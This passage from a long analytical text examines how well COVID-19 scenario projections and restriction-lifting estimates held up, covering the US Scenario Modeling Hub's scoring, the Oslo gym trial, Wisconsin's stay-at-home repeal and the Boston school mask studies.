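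In Imperial's model, the delay cut the peak in admissions by almost two thirds but total deaths over the following year by only about 20%. Much of the benefit came from spreading infections over a longer period, which eases pressure on hospital beds but does less to reduce total deaths.

Some errors cancel in these comparisons. If the assumed vaccine effectiveness is too low, for example, both peaks will be too high, but the percentage reduction may still be about right. An error in the assumed change in behaviour doesn't cancel, because the delay can only help to the extent that people would have mixed more from 21 June than they did under the remaining restrictions. Warwick's comparison assumes that precautionary behaviour would have dropped at once from 75% or more to 13%, and no drop close to this size happened on 19 July. Sonabend and colleagues found that the delay would have mattered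 even more if contacts had risen abruptly, so it mattered less the more slowly people changed their habits. If they would have changed as little in June as they did in July, the true benefit was probably well below either figure in the table.

However, they might have changed more in June. Taking Step 4 on the original date would have opened nightclubs and lifted the limits on gatherings just before the later rounds of the football tournament, when infections rose sharply even with restrictions in place. None of the published comparisons establishes how much larger the crowds would have been.

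## Judging conditional projections: the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Keeling and colleagues judged England's roadmap projections without formally scoring them. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub attempted a stricter evaluation. Its members checked whether each scenario's assumptions had come true, then scored the projections only for the weeks when those assumptions roughly matched events. This worked fairly well for assumptions about vaccines and variants but not for those about restrictions.

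### Four scenarios, several models

American researchers started the hub in December 2020 to produce projections several months ahead. An older project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, already pooled forecasts for the next one to four weeks.

For each round of projections, the organisers consult health officials and choose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant. They set a high and a low level for each, which gives four scenarios. Any team can run its own model on all four. Between four and nine teams took part in each of the 14 rounds the hub published up to November 2022, and most used compartmental models. Each team projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and gave 23 quantiles for each (a quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below).

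Because teams share the same scenarios, their disagreements should come from their models rather than from different guesses about the future, but teams still make many assumptions of their own. For Round 16, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub told teams not to simulate new mandates in response to a surge, but let them include voluntary changes in behaviour if their model already had them. One model might therefore have people become more careful as cases rose, while another had them carry on as before.

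Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish factors that a decision-maker controls from factors that nobody controls. If the aim is to compare policies, at least one of the two factors should be a decision. They concede that the distinction is not always clear. Compliance with restrictions is a good example, because governments choose the rules but people choose how far to follow them.

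### Pooling the models

Suppose one model projects between 1,000 and 2,000 weekly deaths and another projects between 5,000 and 6,000, with every value in each range equally likely. One way to pool the projections is to average their quantiles, which gives a range of 3,000 to 4,000, entirely outside both models' ranges.

The linear opinion pool averages probabilities instead. It gives a 50% chance of 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 5,000 to 6,000, preserving the models' disagreement. Averaging probabilities makes sense if the models are rival hypotheses about the epidemic, while averaging quantiles makes sense if the models are imperfect estimates of the same distribution. The hub came to prefer a trimmed pool, which gives somewhat narrower ranges because it drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging.

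*Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on projections from a similar European hub. Averaging quantiles gave much narrower ranges and lost some of the epidemic shapes that individual models had produced, such as several separate peaks in Belgium.

### The spring 2021 round

The hub's first five rounds all included assumptions about compliance with restrictions. In rounds 3, 4 and 5, restrictions and vaccination were the two main factors. Borchering, Viboud and colleagues (2021) published the fourth round in the CDC's weekly report on 14 May, as *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths, by Vaccination Rates*.

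Six teams used data up to 27 March and projected the next six months. In the high-vaccination scenarios, 50 million people a month received a first dose of the Moderna or Pfizer vaccine, two doses prevented 95% of symptomatic illness, and coverage could reach 90% in each group. In the low-vaccination scenarios, the figures were 45 million, 85% and 75%. All four scenarios assumed that the Alpha variant was 50% more transmissible than earlier strains.

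Each team estimated "NPI adherence" in March, which covered both official restrictions and people's behaviour. The team then lowered it in a straight line from April to either 50% or 80% below the March level by September. The scenarios did not specify which restrictions would end, so a state could reach the same level by reopening bars, dropping its mask rule, or having residents become less careful.

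If precautions blocked half of all transmission in March, for example, the two scenarios would develop like this:

| Date in 2021 | Transmission blocked, slower relaxation | Transmission blocked, faster relaxation | Extra transmission with faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| End of June | 37.5% | 30% | 12% |
| End of September | 25% | 10% | 20% |

A team that thought precautions blocked only 30% of transmission in March would have a gap of 11% by September, not 20%. The same scenario therefore changed R by a different amount in each model.

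In the pooled projections, cases rose through May in all four scenarios and fell sharply by July. Weekly deaths peaked in May at between 7,000 and 11,100, depending on the scenario, and the four interquartile ranges together spanned 5,382 to 15,677 deaths. Faster relaxation worsened the outcome at both levels of vaccination, especially when vaccination was low.

Borchering and colleagues concluded that "even moderate reductions" in adherence undermined the gains from vaccination over the following two to three months. Their four scenarios are poor evidence for this, because precautions fell by at least 50% in every one. No scenario kept precautions at their March level, so the round could compare faster with slower relaxation but could not estimate the effect of relaxing compared with not relaxing.

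The wave was also smaller than projected. By the time the report came out, national cases, admissions and deaths were stable or falling, and April's figures had been at the low end of the projections. The hub's later evaluation describes the projected wave as too long and too large.

### Did the assumptions come true?

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) judged the scenarios separately from the models. They judged each scenario on its plausibility, or how well its assumptions matched events, and the models on their calibration, or how accurate their probabilities would be under the right assumptions.

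Howerton and colleagues judged the scenarios by checking whether the true value of each factor fell between the high and low levels. If a round assumed that vaccine coverage would reach 70% or 80%, for instance, a true figure of 75% counted as a success. The 14 public rounds had 28 factors. Usable data existed for 19 of them, and the scenarios bracketed the true value for 14 of those. Round 4 was one of the failures, because actual vaccination lay between its two levels in only 3 of 26 weeks.

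They then selected the projections to score:

1. They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had left out came to cause more than half of the country's infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the data on vaccination and variants. When they could not choose between two scenarios, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

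New variants made the scenario assumptions obsolete in seven of the 14 rounds, arriving on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). These seven included all five rounds that varied compliance. Alpha disrupted the first of the five and Delta the other four, so only the first 13 of Round 4's 26 weeks counted in the evaluation. By then, the difference in transmission between the two relaxation scenarios in the example above had reached only a little over half its eventual size.

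The selection left 31% of scenario-weeks (one scenario in one week) as plausible. This share is low largely because the evaluation keeps only one or two of the four scenarios for each week, so it could not have exceeded 50% even if no new variant had appeared. A scenario could also count as plausible without being close to what happened, as long as it was closer than the others. In Round 7, actual vaccination was higher than in any scenario, and Howerton and colleagues still kept the nearest one.

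### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a model gives a 95% interval for each of 50 states and the true figure lies inside it in 40 of them, its coverage is 80%. The model is overconfident, because about 47 or 48 should have been inside.

A model could achieve perfect coverage with absurdly wide intervals, so Howerton and colleagues also used the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises width. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome o with probability α, the interval score is:

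IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from o to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each death outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = [½|o − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The hub used 11 intervals, but this example uses two. Suppose two models both have a median of 1,000 weekly deaths. The narrow model has a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200. The wide model has a 50% interval of 800 to 1,200 and a 95% interval of 400 to 1,600.

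| Recorded deaths | WIS of the narrow model | WIS of the wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 52 |
| 1,300 | 204 | 152 |

A lower score is better. The narrow model has the lower score when the median is right. If there are 1,300 deaths, both medians are off by 300, but the outcome falls outside both of the narrow model's intervals and inside the wide model's 95% interval.

### How the projections scored

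In the plausible weeks, the pooled 95% intervals covered 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, compared with 40%, 42% and 42% for a typical single model. Pooling clearly helps, probably because each team accounts for uncertainty within its own model but not for the chance that the model's structure is wrong. The article's abstract describes the pooled coverage as near its target, which is generous, since about a fifth of outcomes fell outside intervals that should have missed one in twenty.

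The pool also performed best more often than any single model, and was among the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons (14 rounds with three outcomes each). Its WIS was 39% to 58% better than that of a naive model that assumed no change from current levels. Four-week-ahead forecasts did better than the pool overall, as expected, because they could use much more recent data.

The pool was much weaker at predicting turns in the epidemic. Howerton and colleagues classed each two-week change as an increase, a decrease or flat. The pool's median was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the true figures rose, it projected a rise only 24% of the time. This is a serious weakness for officials considering lifting a restriction, who mostly want to know whether infections will start to rise.

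New variants don't explain all the failures. The hub's two Delta rounds, one of them published as *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, included the variant and assumed a range of transmissibility that covered most later estimates. They still missed the timing and size of the wave and had the worst scores of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection waning faster than expected and changes in behaviour after a quiet early summer.

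The Omicron rounds the following winter did far better. Early data from South Africa helped, and behaviour was fairly stable. If stable behaviour was an important reason for the success, the Omicron scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would predict a reopening, when behaviour is likely to change.

Howerton and colleagues also checked whether better assumptions led to better projections. If the models were well calibrated, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored best. They did in 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections from less realistic scenarios, or from weeks after a new variant had taken over, scored better, so the pool was sometimes accurate even though its assumptions were wrong. England's March 2021 projections had the same problem.

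### Why nobody could assess the restriction scenarios

Howerton and colleagues list the restriction scenarios of rounds 3, 4 and 5 as impossible to assess because they could find no good data that matched the scenarios on how well the measures worked and how far people complied. (Elsewhere they give the affected rounds as 1 to 4, but they did not assess restrictions in any round.) They had no basis for choosing between the two levels of restrictions in rounds 3 and 4, so they treated both as realistic.

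Vaccination could be assessed because officials count doses. For restrictions, the hub pointed its teams to databases of the rules each state had in force. These show when a mask rule ended, but not how many people kept wearing masks. Phone-location data cover trips but not what people do when they arrive. Even perfect data on behaviour would not have been enough to assess adherence in Round 4, because each team had defined it as a percentage of its own estimate for March.

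A proper assessment would have needed three things:

- A regular survey in each state of behaviour that affects transmission, such as the number of close contacts a day and the share of people wearing masks indoors. It would have had to begin before April, to provide a starting level.
- A record of when each rule began and ended, to help separate the effects of the law from voluntary changes.
- A statement from each team, made in advance, of what its scenarios implied for the survey. A team might have written that an 80% reduction in adherence meant a rise from five contacts a day to eleven.

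The teams could instead have estimated adherence afterwards from cases and deaths, as Warwick did with precautionary behaviour. But the evaluation scores the projections against the same data, so a model would be expected to match the deaths if its level of adherence had been chosen to reproduce them.

The lack of data also makes the scores for these rounds hard to interpret. In Round 4, the evaluation compared the projections for both slower and faster relaxation with the same recorded deaths, but the true level of precautions might have been near one scenario, between the two or outside both. The wave may have been smaller than projected because Americans stayed more careful than either scenario assumed. If they did relax as assumed, there was another error, perhaps in the assumed effect of precautions or the vaccination figures.

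### Scoring a scenario and scoring a difference

According to the hub's instructions, the goal of its projections is to compare scenarios. Howerton and colleagues agree that this comparison is what matters when deciding on an intervention, but they say they did not try to evaluate the comparison.

High scores for individual scenarios would not have settled the matter. Suppose a state relaxes slowly and records 5,000 deaths, and that faster relaxation would have led to 8,000, a number that nobody can observe. Three models make these projections:

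| Model | Slower relaxation | Faster relaxation | Projected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 5,500 | 500 |
| C | 9,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

A and B both score perfectly on the scenario that came true, but B underestimates the effect of faster relaxation by a factor of six. C scores badly but gets the effect right, because its error is the same in both scenarios. The error in the estimated effect is the error in one projection minus the error in the other, and the evaluation can measure only the error for the scenario that came true.

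The intervals for two scenarios don't determine the interval for the difference between them either. In later rounds, the hub began to report differences directly. The hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) projects 1.7 million hospital admissions over fifty weeks without a new variant or a change in vaccination policy, with a 95% interval of 503,000 to 4.5 million. A wider booster campaign would prevent 348,000 of them, with an interval from −64,000 to 759,000. The interval for the difference is about a fifth as wide as the interval for the total, presumably because many errors affect both scenarios alike.

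The negative end of that interval would mean that the campaign put more people in hospital. That is unlikely, and the negative values may partly reflect chance differences between runs. Runge and colleagues, like Kaminsky and colleagues, recommend pairing each run in one scenario with a matching run in the other. Teams can do this only if they keep whole simulated epidemics, because weekly quantiles don't show which runs belong together. The European hub began collecting whole simulations in 2022, and the American hub asked for a sample of 100 per location in Round 16. By then restrictions were no longer one of the American hub's scenario factors, so it never published a comparable interval for the effect of lifting them.

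Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning old projections with corrected assumptions. For restrictions, this would be a policy-conditioned check like the one Google's team made, and it too would test projections only under the policy that governments followed.

The hub's state projections offer a partial test of the projected difference between fast and slow relaxation. Some states relaxed faster than others in the spring of 2021. If the models estimated the effect of relaxation roughly correctly, deaths should have been closer to the fast scenario in those states and closer to the slow one in more cautious states. But states also differed in vaccination, weather and past infections, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of relaxation, and it would need the same missing data on behaviour.

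### Can anyone prove such a scenario wrong?

Quinn, Connolly and colleagues (2025), a large group of critics of pandemic policy, argue in *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* that the scenarios behind that policy were "non-falsifiable". They describe the article as their scientific opinions. They write that modellers told governments what would happen without a measure, but typically did not project what would happen with it. Once a government adopted the measure, nobody could test the warning, and the modellers received no feedback that might have led them to correct their models. They add that later studies judged the measures successful by comparing events with the same kind of untested scenario.

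The hub is a good answer to part of the problem of judging conditional projections. Its teams published their assumptions and probabilities in advance, covered several possible futures, and later scored the results, including the bad ones. The Delta rounds show that such projections can fail even when the main assumption about the variant is right. A projection of the form "if A, then B" can be refuted when A is measurable and roughly comes true.

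The objection largely stands for restrictions. No one could establish whether A had come true in rounds 3 to 5, so a team whose projection failed could always say that people had behaved differently from the scenario. The hub could have avoided this by defining its restriction scenarios using something that surveys measure. Even then, it could have tested only scenarios close to what happened. The credibility of the warning about a policy that a government rejected would still depend on how well the model had done elsewhere.

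Quinn and colleagues think Sweden, which never locked down, provides a rare direct test. Researchers who applied Imperial College's model to Sweden estimated 34,895 deaths in the first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown. Sweden had reported 5,741 by the end of July 2020. A sixfold error is strong evidence against that projection, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the model may have been wrong about the virus or Swedes may have reduced their contacts by more than the scenario assumed. Quinn and colleagues call the scenario "arguably" the closest to what Sweden did, but Howerton and colleagues declined to make that kind of judgement without data.

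Their own view that the pandemic progressed largely independently of government measures has the same problem. It implies that infections would have followed much the same course under other rules, but nobody observed infections under those rules either.

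## When one restriction really was lifted: gyms in Oslo, Wisconsin's stay-at-home order and school masks near Boston

The effect of a restriction is easiest to estimate when the restriction ends for some people but not others, because those still under it show roughly what would have happened without the change. At least three restrictions ended this way. In May 2020, researchers reopened gyms in Oslo to randomly chosen members, and a court struck down Wisconsin's stay-at-home order. In 2022, school districts around Boston dropped their mask rules while two neighbouring districts kept theirs.

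### Gyms in Oslo

Norway closed all its gyms on 12 March 2020. *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* (Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which five Oslo gyms opened about three weeks before the rest, but only to some members. A computer randomly chose 1,896 volunteers who could train and 1,868 who could not. All were aged 18 to 64 and had no condition that put them at high risk. Those who trained had to stay one metre apart, or two during intense exercise. The showers stayed shut, but nobody had to wear a mask.

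About four fifths of the training group used their gym at least once. After two weeks, 3,016 participants returned a swab, and one was positive. That person belonged to the training group but had not been to the gym before the day of the test, and two people at the same workplace had recently tested positive. Nobody in either group went to hospital with COVID-19.

The team had expected about 1% of each group to test positive. They decided in advance to treat the gyms as safe if training raised that share by less than one percentage point, or 1,000 infections per 100,000 people. But Oslo recorded only 105 new cases during those two weeks, about 15 per 100,000 residents, so gyms could have multiplied the recorded risk more than sixtyfold and still met that standard. The upper limit of the result's 95% interval was well below the threshold, at 156 extra infections per 100,000. That still allows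 about an elevenfold risk, or a threefold one if Oslo was detecting only one infection in five.

The antibody tests a month after the start are probably no more informative. Of those tested, 11 people in the training group (0.8%) had antibodies, compared with 27 in the other group (2.4%). Helsingen and colleagues suggest that people without access to a gym may have exercised in less controlled places, though they advise caution. Infections from before the trial are a more likely explanation. Antibodies can last for months, nobody had tested the participants at the start, and 2.4% is about 160 times the share of Oslo's residents who tested positive in the first two weeks. The groups also took part in the testing at different rates, with 89% of the training group returning the first swab but only 71% of the others.

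In *Letter to the editor regarding "Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway"* (2022), Valberg, Gran and colleagues objected that randomisation has little value when almost nobody is infectious. They also pointed out that a member who caught the virus while training could infect a friend in the other group, which would make the gyms look safer than they were. In *Reply to: Letter to the Editor* (2022), Helsingen and colleagues answered that every trial of this kind has the same difficulty, and that the government had considered the virus common enough to keep gyms closed by law.

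That is a good answer for Oslo in June 2020, when there was so little virus in the city that closing the gyms can't have been preventing many infections among healthy members. But the trial is little help to an official deciding whether to open gyms during a winter wave.

The trial is also hard to compare with the models, which rarely have a separate estimate for gyms. Brauner and colleagues, for instance, estimated that closing some high-risk businesses, as a group, reduced R by 18%. And the trial measured the extra risk to members who trained, not the share of all transmission that happens in gyms.

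### Wisconsin's stay-at-home order

Governments usually lift restrictions when cases are falling, so comparing places that have reopened with places that haven't can make reopening look safe. On 13 May 2020, Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's "Safer at Home" order about two weeks before it was due to expire. The court ruled on the health department's legal powers, not on the state of the epidemic, so Dave, Friedson and colleagues (2023) used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Sudden lockdown repeals, social mobility, and COVID-19*.

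They compared Wisconsin with a weighted group of other states, a method called synthetic control. It looks for weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make the average of the other states follow Wisconsin as closely as possible before the ruling. The estimated effect on any later day t is then:

effect(t) = Wisconsin(t) − Σ wⱼ × stateⱼ(t)

Suppose that before the ruling, people travelled 30% less than normal in Wisconsin, 20% less in state A and 35% less in state B. Weighting A by one third and B by two thirds gives an average of 30%, which matches Wisconsin. If travel then recovers to 14% below normal in A and 29% below in B, the same weights put the synthetic Wisconsin at 24% below. If the real Wisconsin is at 22% below, the estimated effect of the ruling is a two-percentage-point increase in travel.

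In practice, the weights have to match figures for a series of days rather than just one. *Synthetic Control Methods for the Evaluation of Single-Unit Interventions in Epidemiology* explains that such comparisons are valid only if the treated place and its controls share a trend, and that a close match over a long period is the main evidence that they do. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers usually repeat the calculation for every other state as if the ruling had happened there.

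Dave and colleagues found that the repeal had little or no effect on movement, cases or deaths in the following month. They concluded that lifting such an order does not simply reverse the effect of imposing it.

Several of the models in earlier sections assumed that lifting a restriction removes its whole effect. The table shows how much infections would have risen after 20 days (four generations of five days) if that effect had disappeared at once. The last row is closest to what happened in Wisconsin, because the state's order also kept bars and many shops closed and banned gatherings.

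| What ends, and whose estimate | Increase in R | Daily infections after 20 days, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home requirement (Brauner and colleagues) | 15% | 1.7 times |
| Stay-at-home requirement (DELPHI) | 63% | 7 times |
| Stay-at-home requirement, business closures and strict limits on gatherings (Brauner and colleagues) | about 110% | about 20 times |

An increase of seven or twenty times would have been hard to miss, even with a delay in reporting cases, but an increase of 1.7 times could have escaped notice in one state's data. Wisconsin is therefore strong evidence against an immediate and complete rebound, but only weak evidence that the order was having no effect.

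A month is also a short time to look for an effect on cases or deaths. In a counterfactual for Sweden, *The lockdown effect* finds that a lockdown would have begun to reduce infections and deaths only after three to four weeks. Possible comparison states were lifting their own orders during the same month (Illinois did so on 30 May), which makes a late effect in Wisconsin harder to see. Movement can respond within a day, so the lack of a jump in movement is more convincing than the lack of an effect on cases or deaths.

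The main objection to the study is that Milwaukee and Dane County, which includes Madison, kept their own restrictions after the state order ended, so the statewide estimate averages places that reopened with places that did not. This could hide a small effect but not a large one. If local rules had covered half the population, and infections in the other half had grown to 20 times the baseline, statewide infections would still have been about ten times the baseline.

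### Why a repeal may change so little

*Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state* finds that in the spring of 2020, movement in American counties dropped by an average of 25.6 percentage points before stay-at-home orders took effect, and that the orders reduced it by another 12.0 points. On these figures, the orders account for about a third of the total drop, so even if everyone had gone back to what they were doing the day before the order, about two thirds would have remained.

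The orders' effect on movement also shrinks by a third in a month, according to *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, so 12 points would become 8. Wisconsin's order was seven weeks old when the court ended it. These effects are national averages, though, and estimates for single states range from a further fall of 35 points in Rhode Island to a rise of about 11 points in Tennessee.

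*What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* suggests that households also take a lockdown as a signal of how severe the outbreak is, whether or not anyone enforces it. People still have that information after the order is repealed. A court ruling about legal powers adds no news about the virus, whereas a governor who lifts an order usually says that the danger has eased. An ordinary reopening might therefore change behaviour more than Wisconsin's did. Because the ruling had nothing to do with the epidemic, it is a good experiment but not a typical example of how restrictions end.

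DELPHI's estimates included the effect of voluntary caution, so they exaggerated the effect of a repeal. A modeller who applies Wisconsin's near-zero result to stay-at-home orders in general will make the opposite mistake, and understate the effect of a government ordering people home at the start of an outbreak or announcing that it is safe to go out again.

### School masks near Boston

Massachusetts ended its statewide mask rule for schools on 28 February 2022. Among 72 school districts in Greater Boston, 46 dropped masks immediately and 24 did so over the next two weeks. Only Boston and neighbouring Chelsea kept their rules until June. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cowger and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of lifting the rule.

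Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If one group of districts always has more cases than another, subtracting each group's earlier rate from its later rate removes that constant gap. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect. Chandra, Høeg and colleagues (2024), in *School Mask Mandates and COVID-19*, reanalysed the data and give the average rates needed for a simple version:

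| Weekly cases per 1,000 people | Before 3 March | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils where masks ended | 8.98 | 7.78 | −1.20 |
| Pupils in Boston and Chelsea | 4.53 | 2.87 | −1.66 |
| Estimated effect on pupils | | | +0.46 |
| Staff where masks ended | 9.84 | 12.69 | +2.85 |
| Staff in Boston and Chelsea | 12.43 | 9.64 | −2.79 |
| Estimated effect on staff | | | +5.64 |

The calculation assumes that without the policy change both groups would have changed by the same amount, an assumption statisticians call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe whether this is true and can only check whether the groups followed similar trends before the policy change.

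Cowger and colleagues used a more elaborate version that allows for districts dropping their mask rules on different dates. They estimated that lifting the rules led to 44.9 additional cases per 1,000 pupils and staff over 15 weeks (95% interval 32.6 to 57.1). That is about 11,900 cases, or a third of all cases in the districts that lifted the rules. The estimate for staff alone was 81.7 per 1,000.

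The simple table gives a much smaller estimate, about 1.2 extra cases per 1,000 a week averaged over pupils and staff, or 18 per 1,000 over 15 weeks. The estimates probably differ because they use different starting points. The table's "before" column covers the school year from September, including the winter Omicron wave, when Boston and Chelsea already had far fewer reported cases than their neighbours. Cowger and colleagues' weekly comparison seems to start from the end of that wave, when rates were similar everywhere, so it counts the whole gap that opened in the spring as an effect of the policy.

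Part of that gap might have appeared anyway. Chandra and colleagues compared the winter wave, when every district required masks, with the spring wave, when only Boston and Chelsea did. In both waves, the case rate in Boston and Chelsea was roughly half the rate in the other districts. This is the most serious problem for the estimate of 44.9, because it suggests that the two groups differ in every large wave, whether or not their mask rules differ.

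### Which districts to compare

Chandra and colleagues also compared Boston and Chelsea with three other groups of districts, farther out in Massachusetts. The "difference" columns below give their estimates of the extra weekly cases per 1,000 after mask requirements ended. The "ratio" columns, calculated from their average rates, show the proportional change where requirements ended divided by that in Boston and Chelsea. A ratio above 1 means cases rose proportionally more, or fell proportionally less, where requirements ended.

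| Districts compared with Boston and Chelsea | Pupils, difference | Pupils, ratio | Staff, difference | Staff, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 70 | +0.46 | 1.37 | +5.64 | 1.66 |
| Others within 50 km | −1.73 | 1.04 | +3.06 | 1.32 |
| 50 to 80 km away | −2.42 | 0.94 | +2.46 | 1.25 |
| Rest of the state | −2.74 | 0.93 | +3.44 | 1.36 |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the data are consistent with either an increase or a decrease in cases after masks ended. For pupils, though, the apparent decrease is mostly a product of subtraction. Pupils' cases fell by 37% in Boston and Chelsea and by 34% in the other districts within 50 kilometres, which is nearly the same. Because those other districts started from more than twice the rate, the same proportional fall was a much larger number of cases, and the subtraction makes dropping masks look protective. Epidemics grow and shrink in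 proportion to their size, so the ratio is a better measure here. (Chandra and colleagues also report ratios from a regression, as low as 0.61 for pupils, but the averages in their own table don't reproduce these.)

On the ratio scale, the four comparisons agree better than the conclusion drawn from them implies. Ending masks was associated with 25% to 66% more staff cases in all four. Pupil cases increased in the original comparison, but there was almost no effect in the other three.

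Past infection could also explain some of the increase. Boston and Chelsea had the highest total case rates in the wider community, and the steepest rise just before March, so more of their residents had recent immunity in the spring. Across the communities studied, those with higher case rates before the change tended to have lower rates afterwards (a correlation of −0.60). Masks would therefore appear to have prevented some infections that were actually prevented by immunity.

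The other is testing. Shira Doron, an infectious-disease physician, told NBC Boston that schools had not actively screened everyone and that testing programmes varied greatly between them. Chandra and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 30% of Black pupils had consent for school testing, compared with more than 60% of white pupils. Boston and Chelsea have far more Black pupils than most other districts. If Boston missed the same share of infections all year, the ratio would be unaffected, but a change in testing around March would bias it up or down.

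Cowger and colleagues addressed several of these points. Their result held when they adjusted for case rates in the community and when they compared Boston and Chelsea only with neighbouring districts. They also noted that districts that kept masks longer had older buildings and more crowded classrooms, which should have led to more infections. The estimated increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 weeks, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a lasting difference in immunity or testing could also produce such a persistent increase.

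Dropping the rules probably did lead to more cases among staff, since that result holds for every comparison group. The data don't support a figure as precise as 44.9, and they leave the effect on pupils unclear.

### From extra cases to a transmission rate

Li, Yang and Cowling (2024), in *Limited impact of lifting universal masks on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in schools*, reproduced the rise in pupils' cases, then repeated the analysis with R in place of the case rate. They found little lasting effect on R, which can be consistent with the rise in cases.

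If a third of the cases in districts that lifted their school mask requirements were due to the change, those districts had 1.5 times as many cases as they otherwise would have. If cases would otherwise have stayed level, a generation lasts five days and the extra infections caused others in the same district, raising R by only about 3.5% would produce that increase over 15 weeks. Such a small difference would be nearly impossible to see in estimates of R from weekly school data. If every infection instead came from outside the schools' own chains of transmission, each person's risk would have had to rise by 50%.

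The same uncertainty makes it hard to check the models' assumptions about masks. In the Victorian model, masks on 90% of people cut transmission in classrooms by two thirds, so removing them would triple it. That increase could fit the Boston result if pupils and staff caught only a small share of their infections in classrooms, but it would be far too high if they caught most of them there. The Boston study also estimates the effect of the mask rule rather than of masks themselves, because many people in the districts that dropped the rule presumably kept wearing them.

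Other models predicted much smaller effects. *Evaluating scenarios for school reopening under COVID19* simulated school reopenings with and without universal masking and found that masks reduced total infections by an average of 0.59% among children and young people and 0.46% among adults. These figures are not directly comparable with the Boston study's estimate of a third, because the model counted infections in the whole community, wherever people caught them, while the Boston study counted reported cases among students and staff.

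A study of the wider community is therefore a fairer comparison for the model. *Impact of lifting school mask mandates on community SARS-CoV-2 cases* (Ertem, Danesharasteh and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,970 American school districts in the 2021–22 school year. It found no consistent change in community case rates in the eight weeks after schools relaxed their mask rules. Hospital admissions rose by at most 1.91 per million residents and deaths by at most 0.62 per million, and a second method showed no difference in either. These results are much closer to the model's small effect than to the large one in Boston, although they would also fit a substantial effect inside schools that hardly spread to the community.

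*SARS-CoV-2 Incidence in K–12 School Districts with Mask-Required Versus Mask-Optional Policies* covers the reverse case, 26 districts in Arkansas that introduced mask requirements in the autumn of 2021. Weekly cases among pupils and staff fell by 3.75 per 1,000 more than cases in the surrounding communities did. The Boston estimate is similar in size and works out at 3.0 additional cases per 1,000 a week after requirements were lifted. The Arkansas schools started with much higher rates than their communities, however, so subtracting the community's fall from the schools' probably exaggerates the effect there too.

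In the spring of 2021, the German city of Tübingen experimented with relaxing restrictions for people with a negative rapid test. The county's weekly case rate rose from below 50 per 100,000 to almost 150 by Easter, and many people declared the experiment a failure. *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?* compares the county with similar ones and uses an extended SEIR model to separate additional infections from those detected through extra testing. It concludes that the reopening caused a small increase in infections. The study used the model to interpret the outcome afterwards, so it did not test a prediction made in advance.

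### From one district to a whole country

An estimate from one place may understate the effect of lifting a restriction nationally, because infections spread between places. The problem is clearest when a restriction ends for only a few people, as in Oslo, where gyms stayed shut to everyone outside the training group. It is smaller for Wisconsin, where the order ended for the whole state, and around Boston, where 70 of the 72 districts dropped masks.

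Suppose that in every district 100 people are infected in each generation, half by others in the district and half by people from elsewhere. R is 1, so infections stay level. One district then lifts a restriction, which raises transmission within it by 20%, so each infected person there infects an average of 0.6 others in the district instead of 0.5. People from elsewhere still infect 50 people in the district each generation. Infections per generation rise from 100 to 125 and then level off.

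If every district lifts the same restriction, the infections arriving from elsewhere increase too. R rises to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 everywhere, and infections grow by 10% per generation. After 15 weeks they would be about seven times as high, ignoring immunity and any caution people show in response. A study that compared the first district with its neighbours would have correctly measured a 25% increase there, but that figure would be far too low for the whole country.

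Spillover also makes local comparisons understate the effect. If pupils in a district without masks infect people in Boston, cases rise in both groups, and the difference between them shrinks. This would lower the Boston estimate, while differences in immunity would raise it, and the published data can't show which bias is larger.

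## When people and governments react: Germany in 2021 and simulations with language models

The sevenfold rise in infections in the example above assumes that nobody reacts. In reality, people see fewer friends as hospitals fill up, and governments bring back rules they had dropped. Infections then fall, and people relax again. Most lifting scenarios from 2020 and 2021 leave out this feedback. Perra, Balcan and colleagues had already warned in *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* (2011) that models without it would be of limited use when knowledge of a disease changes how people behave.

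### One lifting scenario, with and without feedback

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, use equations in which the transmission rate falls as deaths rise. One of them divides the normal rate by 1 + ζD, where D is the number of deaths a day and ζ is the strength of people's response. The same form works for daily hospital admissions, H:

R = Rₘ / (1 + H/100)

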